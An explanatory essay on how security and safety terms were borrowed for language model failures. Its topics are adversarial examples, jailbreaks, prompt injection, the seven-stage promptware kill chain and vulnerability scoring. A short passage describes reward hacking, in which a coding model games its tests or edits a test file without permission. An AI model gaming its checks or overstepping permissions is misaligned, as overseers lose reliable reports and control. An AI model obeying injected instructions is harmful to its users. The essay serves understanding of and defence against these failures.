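# How security and safety terms changed meaning when applied to language model failures

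## What did these words mean before they were applied to language models?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When they fail, researchers, companies and lawmakers describe the failure in words borrowed from older fields. *Attack*, *exploit* and *vulnerability* come from computer security, and *hazard* and *safety* come from engineering. *Red teaming* was a military practice, and *hallucination* came from psychiatry by way of computer vision. Most of these words changed meaning somewhat when they were borrowed, and people disagree about whether the changes did any harm. Judging that requires knowing what the words meant before, which for most of them means knowing a little computer security and safety engineering.

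In one example of a failure, a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a 12-kilogram child, and the chatbot replies with ten times the correct dose.

A security engineer would want to know whether someone caused the error deliberately. If the parent asked an honest question and the model got the sum wrong, there was no attacker and nobody bypassed any protection, so the engineer may well file the case as an ordinary bug. If a stranger had hidden instructions on a web page that the chatbot read before answering, the same wrong number would be the result of an attack.

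The stranger matters less to a safety engineer, who starts from the fact that a reply can give parents the wrong dose. The engineer asks how badly that dose could hurt a child, how often this will happen, and what could prevent a parent from giving it.

An alignment researcher would ask why the model behaved this way. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values its designers or users intend. The model may have learned the right dose but given another because its training rewarded confident answers. If it had never learned the dose, many researchers would call the failure a lack of capability, not an alignment problem.

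### Computer security

Security work starts with an asset. *Explore Terms*, the public glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an asset as anything that has value, including information, equipment, people and reputations. The organisation that owns the asset has a security policy, a set of rules for how it manages, protects and distributes its information.

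A security policy usually protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Suppose a hospital keeps a table of drug doses next to its patients' records. The records are confidential if only authorised people can read them. The table has integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority, and it is available if a nurse can open it on demand. None of these properties requires the information to be true, so all three still hold if an authorised pharmacist types a wrong dose into the table, or if a chatbot answers an honest question wrongly.

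An adversary is a person, group or government that does damage or means to. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a system's design, implementation or operation that someone could use to violate the security policy. CISA defines an exploit as a technique for doing so. An attack is the deliberate attempt itself, which Shirey says "derives from an intelligent threat".

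In the hospital, the vulnerability might be a search box that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The exploit is a line of text that the database will treat as a command. The attack happens when someone types that line to change 5 milligrams to 50, and the result is a loss of integrity. Shirey also defines *attack* as the method rather than the act, so even in 2007 a security engineer could use the word for a technique that nobody was using.

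Some vulnerabilities don't need fixing. Shirey calls a vulnerability tolerable if the attack is very difficult, or if an easy attack would gain the attacker little. This judgement depends on the attacker's skill and motives. Security engineers write their assumptions about these into a threat model, a term that alignment researchers often use differently.

Usage across the field is less consistent than these definitions suggest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions in its *Glossary*, mostly from its own publications, and warns readers not to treat them as "official" or "preferred". The entry for *vulnerability* contains eighteen definitions, several of them near duplicates. Many cover weaknesses that someone can trigger by accident as well as exploit on purpose, and one covers any software mistake that permits unintended behaviour, without requiring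 an adversary. The entry for *attack* is shorter and more uniform. One definition requires malicious activity, and another requires an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. *Attack* therefore has a clearer older meaning to compare against, while anyone who claims that machine learning researchers changed the meaning of *vulnerability* has to specify which older meaning they are using.

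### Safety engineering

In the dominant definition used in safety engineering, a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm, where harm traditionally means harm to human health, property or the environment (Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, builds on the same idea. Industries such as car manufacturing have their own versions of the standard.

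Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures, which ordinary English hardly separates. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017), a joint vocabulary from three standards bodies, defines an error as, among other things, a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the manifestation of that error in the software. A failure is visible from outside the system, which stops performing a required function or performs it outside specified limits.

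An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, illustrates the sequence from error to fault to failure. The error is a programmer confusing milligrams with micrograms. The fault is the wrong constant this leaves in the code, perhaps for years. The failure occurs when a nurse selects the one drug that uses the constant and the pump delivers a thousand times too much. The distinction matters in practice because testers count failures while programmers repair faults, and a single fault can produce failures that look quite different.

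The standard lists three senses of *error* and five of *fault*, and some of them reverse the example's order, so that a fault causes an error (an incorrect state inside the machine). The 2020 entry for *failure* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note excludes items that consist of software only. The exclusion makes sense for a definition meant for parts that wear out, such as bearings, because a program with a wrong constant never had the required ability in the first place. The definition in IEC 61508, which the OPC Foundation reproduces in its own industrial standards, is wider and includes operation "in any way other than as required".

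A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anything has failed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane for a turn. The car could do this perfectly and still cut in front of somebody, so a separate safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. Khlaaf groups alignment with the first requirement because it concerns whether a system does what people want, whereas safety has to cover the harm a system does while meeting its designers' wishes.

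In its vocabulary entry for *hazard*, the IEC (2013) uses the English word *risk* for the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply probability by severity for each possible outcome and add up the results. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces this notion of risk as expected harm to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre presented to the Royal Society in 1711. Engineers who lack exact figures use bands instead. In Khlaaf's example of a language model whose text treats social groups unequally, the severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", a band that runs from one in a thousand to one in ten.

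Invented numbers can illustrate the paracetamol case. If one dosing answer in 10,000 is dangerously high, parents ask a million such questions a year, and one parent in twenty acts on a bad answer without checking it, there would be 100 dangerous answers and five overdoses a year. A notice that persuaded half of the parents who would not have checked to read the packet would halve the risk, to two or three overdoses a year, without making the model any more accurate. Fearnley and Habli point out that no universal standard settles whether a risk is acceptable, and that the answer involves value judgements.

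A security engineer would distrust the figure of one in 10,000 because it describes ordinary parents asking ordinary questions, and an adversary who can choose the question will choose one that works. According to Khlaaf, safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from its surroundings.

### Why a language model is hard to fail

Engineers write a conventional program line by line. To make a language model, they design a very large network of adjustable numbers and write a training procedure that alters those numbers, using an enormous quantity of text, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Further training steers it towards replies that people, or other models, rate highly. When a user asks a question, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, usually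 with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Khlaaf says that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

This makes the sequence of error, fault and failure hard to apply. A failure is a departure from a required function or a specified limit, and nobody specified what the model must reply about a child of 12 kilograms. The developer may have a general aim, such as accurate answers to medical questions, but that aim sets no limit. If the developer does set one, and requires 99.9% of dosing answers to be correct, a model can meet the specification and still tell this parent to give a tenfold overdose. No single answer, however bad, would be a failure as the standard defines it.

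The fault is just as hard to identify. An engineer can point to the wrong constant in the infusion pump and correct it. The chatbot's answer is computed from billions of numbers, and the computer may have carried out every multiplication exactly as the code prescribes. There may also be no human error at the start of the sequence, unless one counts the choice of training data or the decision to let the chatbot discuss doses.

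This contrast has limits, because plenty of ordinary software has a poor specification or none. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow for that by noting that a specification can itself contain faults. A company can also write a strict requirement for the product around the model, for instance that its app must never show a dose above the maximum on the packet, and check every reply against a table. *Failure* then has its usual meaning, though it applies to the app. *Hazard* carries over to language models more easily because its meaning doesn't depend on a specification. *Risk* is harder to apply. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that engineers could not quantify the novel and unpredictable failures of such models as they do for industrial control systems, and without a likelihood, half of the risk calculation is missing.

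### Drift, creep and what would count as evidence

Linguists use the term semantic drift for a change, over time or between communities, in what a word refers to or implies. Drift can be harmless, as with *awesome*, which once described something that inspired dread. But a word can also keep its old connotations after what it refers to has changed. *Attack* suggests an enemy with a purpose, and a reader may still picture one when the writer means only a method for finding inputs on which a model does badly.

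Words for harm tend to widen gradually in meaning, a pattern the psychologist Nick Haslam named *concept creep* in 2016. His standard example is bullying. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) recounts that psychologists in the 1970s used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It then spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases, including adults in workplaces, shunning and online messages. It also spread vertically, to milder cases, such as acts that were unintentional, happened once, or had a target of equal or higher standing. Fearnley and Habli argue that *safety* has widened in both directions in AI.

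The evidence for creep in psychology is good but uneven. Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that several harm concepts had broadened. They also describe a review of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. The review found no general loosening of the criteria, although the definitions of some conditions, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and autism, did widen. Evidently, a word's meaning can broaden in general use while official definitions mostly stay the same, or the reverse, and the same may be true of terms in AI.

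Complaints about the vocabulary of language model failures tend to treat three claims as one: that a word's meaning changed, that people misunderstand one another as a result, and that they make different decisions because of it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Comparing old and new definitions, or examining a large body of dated text, can establish that a meaning changed.

A change in a word's meaning does not establish that readers misunderstood it. Kitsik (2025), in the philosophy paper *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that broadening a word's meaning leads to misunderstanding, because speakers can always add a qualifying phrase or coin a new term. Kitsik's example is that Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes and do not confuse the two. The argument is persuasive for conversation, where people can ask each other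 what they meant, but weaker for a statute or a benchmark score, whose readers cannot ask. Showing misunderstanding requires cases in which readers understood something different from what the writer meant.

A word can change decisions even when everyone understands one another. Kitsik describes two ways this could happen. The word may stir emotion and so make people give a problem higher priority, or it may bring the problem under a commitment that an institution has already made. For example, a university that has promised to act on sexual harassment must act on whatever people come to call sexual harassment, even if the term stirs no emotion in its rector. Both mechanisms are plausible, but plausibility is not a measured effect. Haslam and colleagues cite a finding that people with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to think a victim of workplace sexism deserved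 compensation. However, a general sensitivity to harm could explain both the broader concepts and the support for compensation.

The same problem is worse in AI because the technology changed at the same time as the words. If a company starts spending more on a class of failures in the year it starts calling them vulnerabilities, the new name may have caused the increase, or the failures may have become more dangerous. To tell which, a researcher would need cases where people treated the same failure differently under different names, or an experiment that changed only the name.

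## How did "attack" and "exploit" come to describe what people type into a model?

*Attack* entered machine learning through spam filtering, where it kept its security meaning because spammers were trying to defeat the filters. About ten years later, researchers studying image classifiers began to use it for a mathematical search that needs no opponent. People who test chatbots inherited both meanings. *Exploit* has two further meanings within machine learning. *Jailbreak* comes from a comparison with phones and *prompt injection* from a comparison with databases, and both comparisons fit only in part.

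### Spam filters had real opponents

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. Early filters used examples to learn which words were common in spam and which were common in ordinary mail. Spammers responded by adding ordinary words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found new ones.

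*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a mathematical game. In essence, the filter scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam, and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The adversary can change words, but every change has a cost, because a message that no longer describes the product sells less of it. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

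Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message is five points over the threshold. Misspelling the product's name removes four points and costs the spammer 0.2 pence in lost sales. Each added friendly sentence removes one point and costs 0.1 pence. The cheapest disguise is one misspelling and one friendly sentence, for 0.3 pence. A spammer who expects to earn 0.5 pence from a delivered message will use it, and one who expects to earn 0.2 pence won't.

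Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew everything about the other. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to construct "adversarial attacks" on it, and tried their methods on real spam data.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, then narrowed the meaning of *attack*. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a network and learns to tell normal traffic from break-ins. Many researchers called the break-ins attacks, but Barreno and colleagues called them intrusions and kept *attack* for attempts to mislead the learning program itself. They called an attack causative if the attacker slips misleading examples into the training data, and exploratory if the attacker leaves the training alone and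 probes the finished program. By that scheme, everything a user types into a finished chatbot to make it misbehave is an exploratory attack.

By 2006 the target of an attack could be a learned model as well as a computer, but the attacker was still a malicious person. Later researchers often overlooked this work. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain of the misconception that the field began in 2014, and trace the field back to spam research from 2004.

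### An attack with no attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had little to do with security. They tested whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes very slightly. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see but that made the classifier get the image wrong. In one set of pictures, it labelled every altered image an ostrich.

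Random noise affects a network much less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those looked almost normal. Some of the adversarial digits also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the flaw was not limited to one network.

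Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster way to find these images and an explanation of why they exist. The problem they posed became the standard one. Write *f*(*x*) for the label that a classifier gives to an image *x*. The task is to find a change *d*, no larger than a chosen limit *e*, that alters the label:

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

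The double bars denote size, which Goodfellow and colleagues measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. In one demonstration, they set *e* to about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The formula is based on the assumptions that the original label was right and that such a small change cannot turn a picture of a panda into a picture of something else.

Their explanation starts with a simple classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.01 typically moves the total by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by the same amount moves the total by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000, which is 5, or a hundred times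 as much.

Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then moves every pixel by *e* in that direction. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, although people could still read them easily.

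Neither paper calls the procedure an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues mention an adversary, but mainly to describe the worst case. The label came with later work. CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers, implements the fast gradient sign method as a function named `attacks.fgsm()`, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains "the intuition behind the attack". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still sorts the field's methods into attacks and defences.

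In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary has something to gain, bears a cost for every change and gives up when the cost exceeds the gain. The formula for adversarial examples has no term for gain or cost. Its only limit on the search is *e*, a rough measure of how visible a change is, so a student testing her own model, a car maker looking for defects and a criminal could all run the same "attack". Shirey's 2007 security glossary already defined *attack* as a method as well as an act, but the method was still a way to violate somebody's security policy.

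### Did anyone need to attack this way?

Goodfellow also co-wrote a detailed objection, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper reviewed the literature on defending classifiers against small changes and found that well over fifty papers followed roughly the same rules. An attacker receives a random image, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. The paper described most of this work as "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern.

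"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examined the scenarios that researchers had used to justify their work. Perhaps the most common was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wanted the car to miss the sign could simply knock it over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wanted to avoid fines from traffic cameras might alter a number plate imperceptibly, but a spray that overexposes the photograph would work better because it also defeats a human reviewer.

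Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product for which an attacker needed changes to an input to be undetectable. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers put up with the obvious changes. Spammers compose whole images from scratch.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. *Attack* had thus come to include doing what an honest user does. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each still left some errors on ordinary images, and many defences made it easier by increasing those errors.

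In one of their experiments, they tested the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the rules it was designed for. They went outside those rules by altering the background of each image as much as they liked while the digits stayed readable, and the defence failed completely. Even when they only drew a line across the image at random, they found an error after a median of six attempts.

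Gilmer and colleagues accused researchers of working on the wrong problem, a more serious charge than using a word loosely. They quote papers that called small changes a major security concern, so some researchers did draw conclusions about security from a formula that didn't include an attacker. It is less clear that the vocabulary was to blame. The formula also gave researchers an easy score to compete on, and Gilmer and colleagues say that quantifiable rules encourage follow-up work, so the same problem might have attracted just as many papers under a neutral name.

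Later writers mostly failed to find attackers who behave as the formula assumes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes how Apruzzese and colleagues, in a collaboration between academics and industry, could not identify anyone who computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group on the lack of concrete evidence that intruders have evaded detection this way, and adds that a real attacker cannot see a deployed detector's gradients.

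*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real cases, mainly from a public list maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. A recurring problem is that academics staged the attack without malicious purpose, sometimes against a working product, which leaves it unclear who else would want to do it. This evidence is limited because an intruder who evades a detector doesn't announce it, and because much of the discussion concerns network traffic, which is harder to adjust than pixels.

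Some researchers reply that real attackers may get similar results with cruder methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes that they would try random changes and keep the best ones. If so, a test that uses gradients would approximate what they could do. The assumption is reasonable, but it is not an observation of real attackers.

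Goodfellow replied that the search can be useful even if no attacker ever appears. According to a note in the paper with Gilmer, he considers work on small changes valuable basic research when it reveals how neural networks fail. The 2014 experiments support him. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples as well as normal ones, its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A proof about the worst case can also be useful without an attacker. If an engineer can prove that no change smaller than *e* alters the answer, then camera noise smaller than *e* cannot alter it either.

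Such a proof is rare, though, and a search that finds nothing cannot replace one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that other researchers found to be weaker than reported when they searched harder. A search that finds a bad input shows that one exists, but not how often one will turn up. A tester of the chatbot that gives parents paracetamol doses could look for the phrasing of the question that produces the worst answer. Finding it would help an engineer repair the model, but would not show how many parents use that phrasing.

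Which model an engineer should choose can also depend on whether an attacker is present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model did worse than an undefended one on ordinary images but better on adversarial ones. Choosing the defended model made sense only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

By the time the public could experiment with chatbots, *attack* no longer implied hostility. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail. The paper calls this activity "attacking" the models and defines it as "non-malicious". *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes using attacks as "allies" for socially useful purposes.

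### Three ways to exploit something

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used *exploit* in roughly its security sense when they asked whether an attacker could exploit properties of machine learning to disrupt a system.

"Exploit" has a harmless meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program must choose between exploiting, which means taking the option that has worked best so far, and exploring, which means trying another in case it is better. Its designers want it to exploit in this sense. Suppose a news site has shown one headline 1,000 times and got 60 clicks, and has shown another ten times and got none. The program would exploit by showing the first headline again, or explore by showing the second. Exploring is sensible here because even a headline as good as the first would get no clicks in ten showings more than half the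 time.

Researchers also say that a model exploits its reward when it scores well without doing the task. For example, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model writes a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, it earns the reward without solving the problem. This use is closer to the security meaning because the model takes advantage of a flaw. But the flaw is in the developer's measure of success, no outsider is involved, and the model may have had permission for everything it did. The model also need not have intended anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

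Gilmer and colleagues described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. To make an adversarial example, a search changes the input until the classifier's answer is wrong. Reward exploitation also fits the law, but there training changes the model rather than the input, until a high score no longer means good work.

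When a model can run commands, a single action can be an exploit in both the reward sense and the security sense. A coding model that earns its reward by editing a test file it had no permission to edit has exploited the reward and also violated a security policy. Readers of an incident report can't tell from the phrase "the model exploited a flaw" alone whether the model used a loophole or broke in.

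### Jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking a model

Soon after Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, owners began to *jailbreak* it, or remove Apple's restrictions so they could install whatever software they liked. Chatbot users adopted the word for inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking a chatbot both remove a restriction that a company imposed on its own customers, but they have little else in common. A phone jailbreak alters the operating system of a device the user owns, and usually lasts until an update removes it. To jailbreak a chatbot, a user usually sends text to a model running on the developer's computers. The text doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. The comparison works better for models that anyone can download, because users have their own copy.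 Even then, retraining the copy to stop refusing requests is more like jailbreaking a phone than typing a clever prompt is.

The phone comparison also makes the user sound like an owner claiming a right, whereas security writers tend to describe the same person as an intruder. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) classify jailbreaking as privilege escalation, the security term for gaining powers reserved for others. They acknowledge that the fit is loose, since a model has no user accounts or administrator to impersonate, and they redefine *privilege* as the model's willingness to do what it can do but has learned to refuse. An ordinary computer checks who is asking and applies a rule, but a model has only a learned tendency to refuse, which rewording the request may get around.

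Not every jailbreak does much harm. Brodt and colleagues say that early jailbreaks, which got chatbots to produce abuse or bomb-making instructions, had limited security impact because people could generally find such material elsewhere. That reasoning becomes weaker as models become able to give help that is hard to find elsewhere.

### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of a trick that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. He asked the model to translate text that contained an instruction to disregard the request and print something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called this "a form of security exploit" and proposed the name *prompt injection*. Developers were already building products by joining their own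 instructions to whatever a user typed, so anyone could take over such a product by typing instructions.

Willison took the name from SQL injection, which he called "the obvious parallel". Within days Hackaday (2022), a technology site, had repeated the comparison. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases, and the attacker in the hospital example used SQL injection to change the dose. When a nurse types a drug's name into a search box, a carelessly written program inserts the typed text directly into a command. The database reads the combined text from left to right to separate commands from names, and a quotation mark shows where a name ends. If an attacker types a quotation mark and then a command, the database treats the name as finished and runs the attacker's command.

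Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart:

1. The program gives the database a command with an empty slot where the drug's name will go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command, which is to find the row whose name matches the slot and return the dose.
3. The program supplies the typed text separately, as the value for the slot.
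4. The database compares that value with the names in its table. It never looks for commands in it, so a quotation mark is just another character.

An attacker can still type a command, but the database will only look for a drug with that very strange name.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise letters from other doctors. The program joins the instruction to summarise and the text of the letter into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each word of its reply from the whole sequence. Unlike the database, which settles the structure of its command first, the model does not settle what its task is before reading the letter. It also cannot treat the letter as meaningless characters, because it has to understand the letter to summarise it. The letter might contain an instruction for the patient to take two tablets a day, which the summary should report, or an instruction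 for the model to recommend a different drug, which the model should not obey. Both would be in plain English, so the model can tell them apart only by their meaning.

Developers can mark which part of the input is the instruction and train the model to give that part priority. But the marks are also part of the input, and the model learns the priority from examples, so unusual text may override it. Willison had hoped for an equivalent of parameterised queries, which would let developers supply instructions and data separately. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately and was still vulnerable to prompt injection. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to the original post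 that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

The name "prompt injection" was nevertheless still associated with SQL injection, a problem that programmers know how to fix. David C argued that this makes the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. According to David C, many security professionals with web application experience assume that the two problems are conceptually similar. This is direct evidence that the term has misled readers, although it comes from one expert's conversations, not a survey.

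David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater powers on the attacker's behalf. David C argues that programmers cannot repair a language model the way they can repair an ordinary confused deputy, and should limit the damage instead. One rule is that a model reading a person's text should have no more power than that person. For example, a hospital's assistant that reads emails from strangers should not be able to use tools that the hospital would never give to a stranger.

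The choice between these names has practical consequences because a team that expects a complete fix may connect a model to sensitive systems while it waits for one, which it might not do if it expected no fix. David C warns of a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL, but gives no example of a team that chose wrongly because of the comparison. The technical part of the argument has held up so far. In June 2026, security researcher Ariel Fogel gave the same explanation of the problem and still described it as unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

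### Is it malware?

Brodt and colleagues object to the SQL comparison because it understates the damage, not because it makes the problem look too easy to fix, as David C says. In their view, SQL injection usually affects one database, whereas a prompt injection can reach whatever the model can reach, including email, files and household devices. That contrast is somewhat too sharp, since David C points out that SQL injection can also let an attacker run programs on the database's server. Brodt and colleagues also complain that *prompt injection* has become a catch-all label for attacks on products built around language models.

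One paper proposes the word *promptware* for inputs that use a model to behave like malware, and divides an attack into seven stages. Most of the stages' names come from the "kill chain", a scheme that security analysts use to describe a campaign against a computer network.

| Stage | What happens when the target is a language model |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker gets text into the model's input, for example through a web page or a calendar invitation |
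| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The text gets the model to look for files and tools within its reach |
| Persistence | The text stays in the model's saved memory, or in a document that the model will read again |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker over the internet |
| Lateral movement | The text spreads to other users or programs, for example by copying itself into outgoing emails |
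| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data or a payment |

Brodt and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification, and an attack can skip stages. The scheme helps distinguish *prompt injection* from *jailbreak*, terms people often use interchangeably. In the scheme, prompt injection means getting text into the model's input, while a jailbreak means overcoming a refusal. A hidden instruction to forward an email may not need a jailbreak, because the assistant routinely forwards emails.

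To show that the stages occur in practice, Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 had two or three stages each. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm that spread between email assistants, and several later attacks reached five stages. According to the paper's abstract, at least 21 of the 36 had four or more stages. The introduction gives the number as at least 15, but the paper's list of cases fits the higher figure.

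The trend is real, but it mostly reflects what researchers could demonstrate. Many of the 36 cases are demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent ones. Models also gained memory and tools during those years, which gave researchers more to use in demonstrations. Even the case that Brodt and colleagues describe as the first real financial loss is ambiguous. In November 2024, somebody persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but this was part of a public contest in which people paid to try.

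In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, to find out what real attackers were trying to achieve. The researchers searched for known patterns of prompt injection and checked the results. According to SecurityWeek, they found harmless pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks.

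Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint's researchers thought that identical templates on several sites pointed to organised tools, and Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's scan did not cover private emails or shared documents, which carried many of the attacks that Brodt and colleagues describe, and because it searched for known patterns, it would miss new ones.

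The term *malware campaign* may be starting to fit what a few people do on public web pages, but it doesn't describe most of them. Even *attack* is often too strong. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term *indirect prompt injection* to instructions that site owners and contributors put in web pages, as well as to those of adversaries. Under this usage, site owners who add a line to their own website asking AI agents to leave have carried out a prompt injection.

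## When does a model failure count as a vulnerability?

A software company that accepts a failure as a *vulnerability* may have to publish a record of it, rate its severity, meet a deadline and pay whoever reported it. If the company files the failure under another name, it may still fix it, but most of these expectations don't apply. Companies therefore have practical reasons to consider whether to call a jailbreak or a false statement a vulnerability, and they have reached different answers.

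### What the label sets in motion

A vulnerability may receive a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a typical record, CVE-2024-3303, for a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. The flaw allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue (GitLab's term for a bug report or task). The record lists the affected versions, so customers can check whether they need to upgrade.

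At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers described the catalogue as a naming system that leaves users to decide which flaws to fix first, so a flaw with an identifier is not necessarily urgent. Hundreds of organisations can assign identifiers, and a software company that can do so usually makes the first decision on whether a flaw in its own products gets one.

Analysts rate severity separately, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, they rate the loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) as none, low or high, which count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula for impact is:

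impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

The analyst then adds as many as 3.9 points for how easily someone could exploit the flaw, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. But if the impact is zero, the score is zero.

The chatbot that told a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of paracetamol scores 0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) if the parent asked an honest question, because there was no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the chatbot gave that answer after reading instructions a stranger had hidden in a web page, an analyst could rate the loss of integrity as high and arrive at 6.5 out of 10. The danger to the child is the same in both cases. CVSS version 4.0 has an optional field for safety, but it doesn't change the base score.

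The person who reports a flaw often sets the deadline by agreeing to keep it secret for a fixed period. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), a post by the researcher Håkon Måløy about malicious instructions that spread through Word documents, describes a 90-day period that was extended twice, to 144 days. As Cybersecurity Dive reported, CISA has also issued a binding directive telling US federal agencies which vulnerabilities to deal with first, and some laws require companies to report vulnerabilities.

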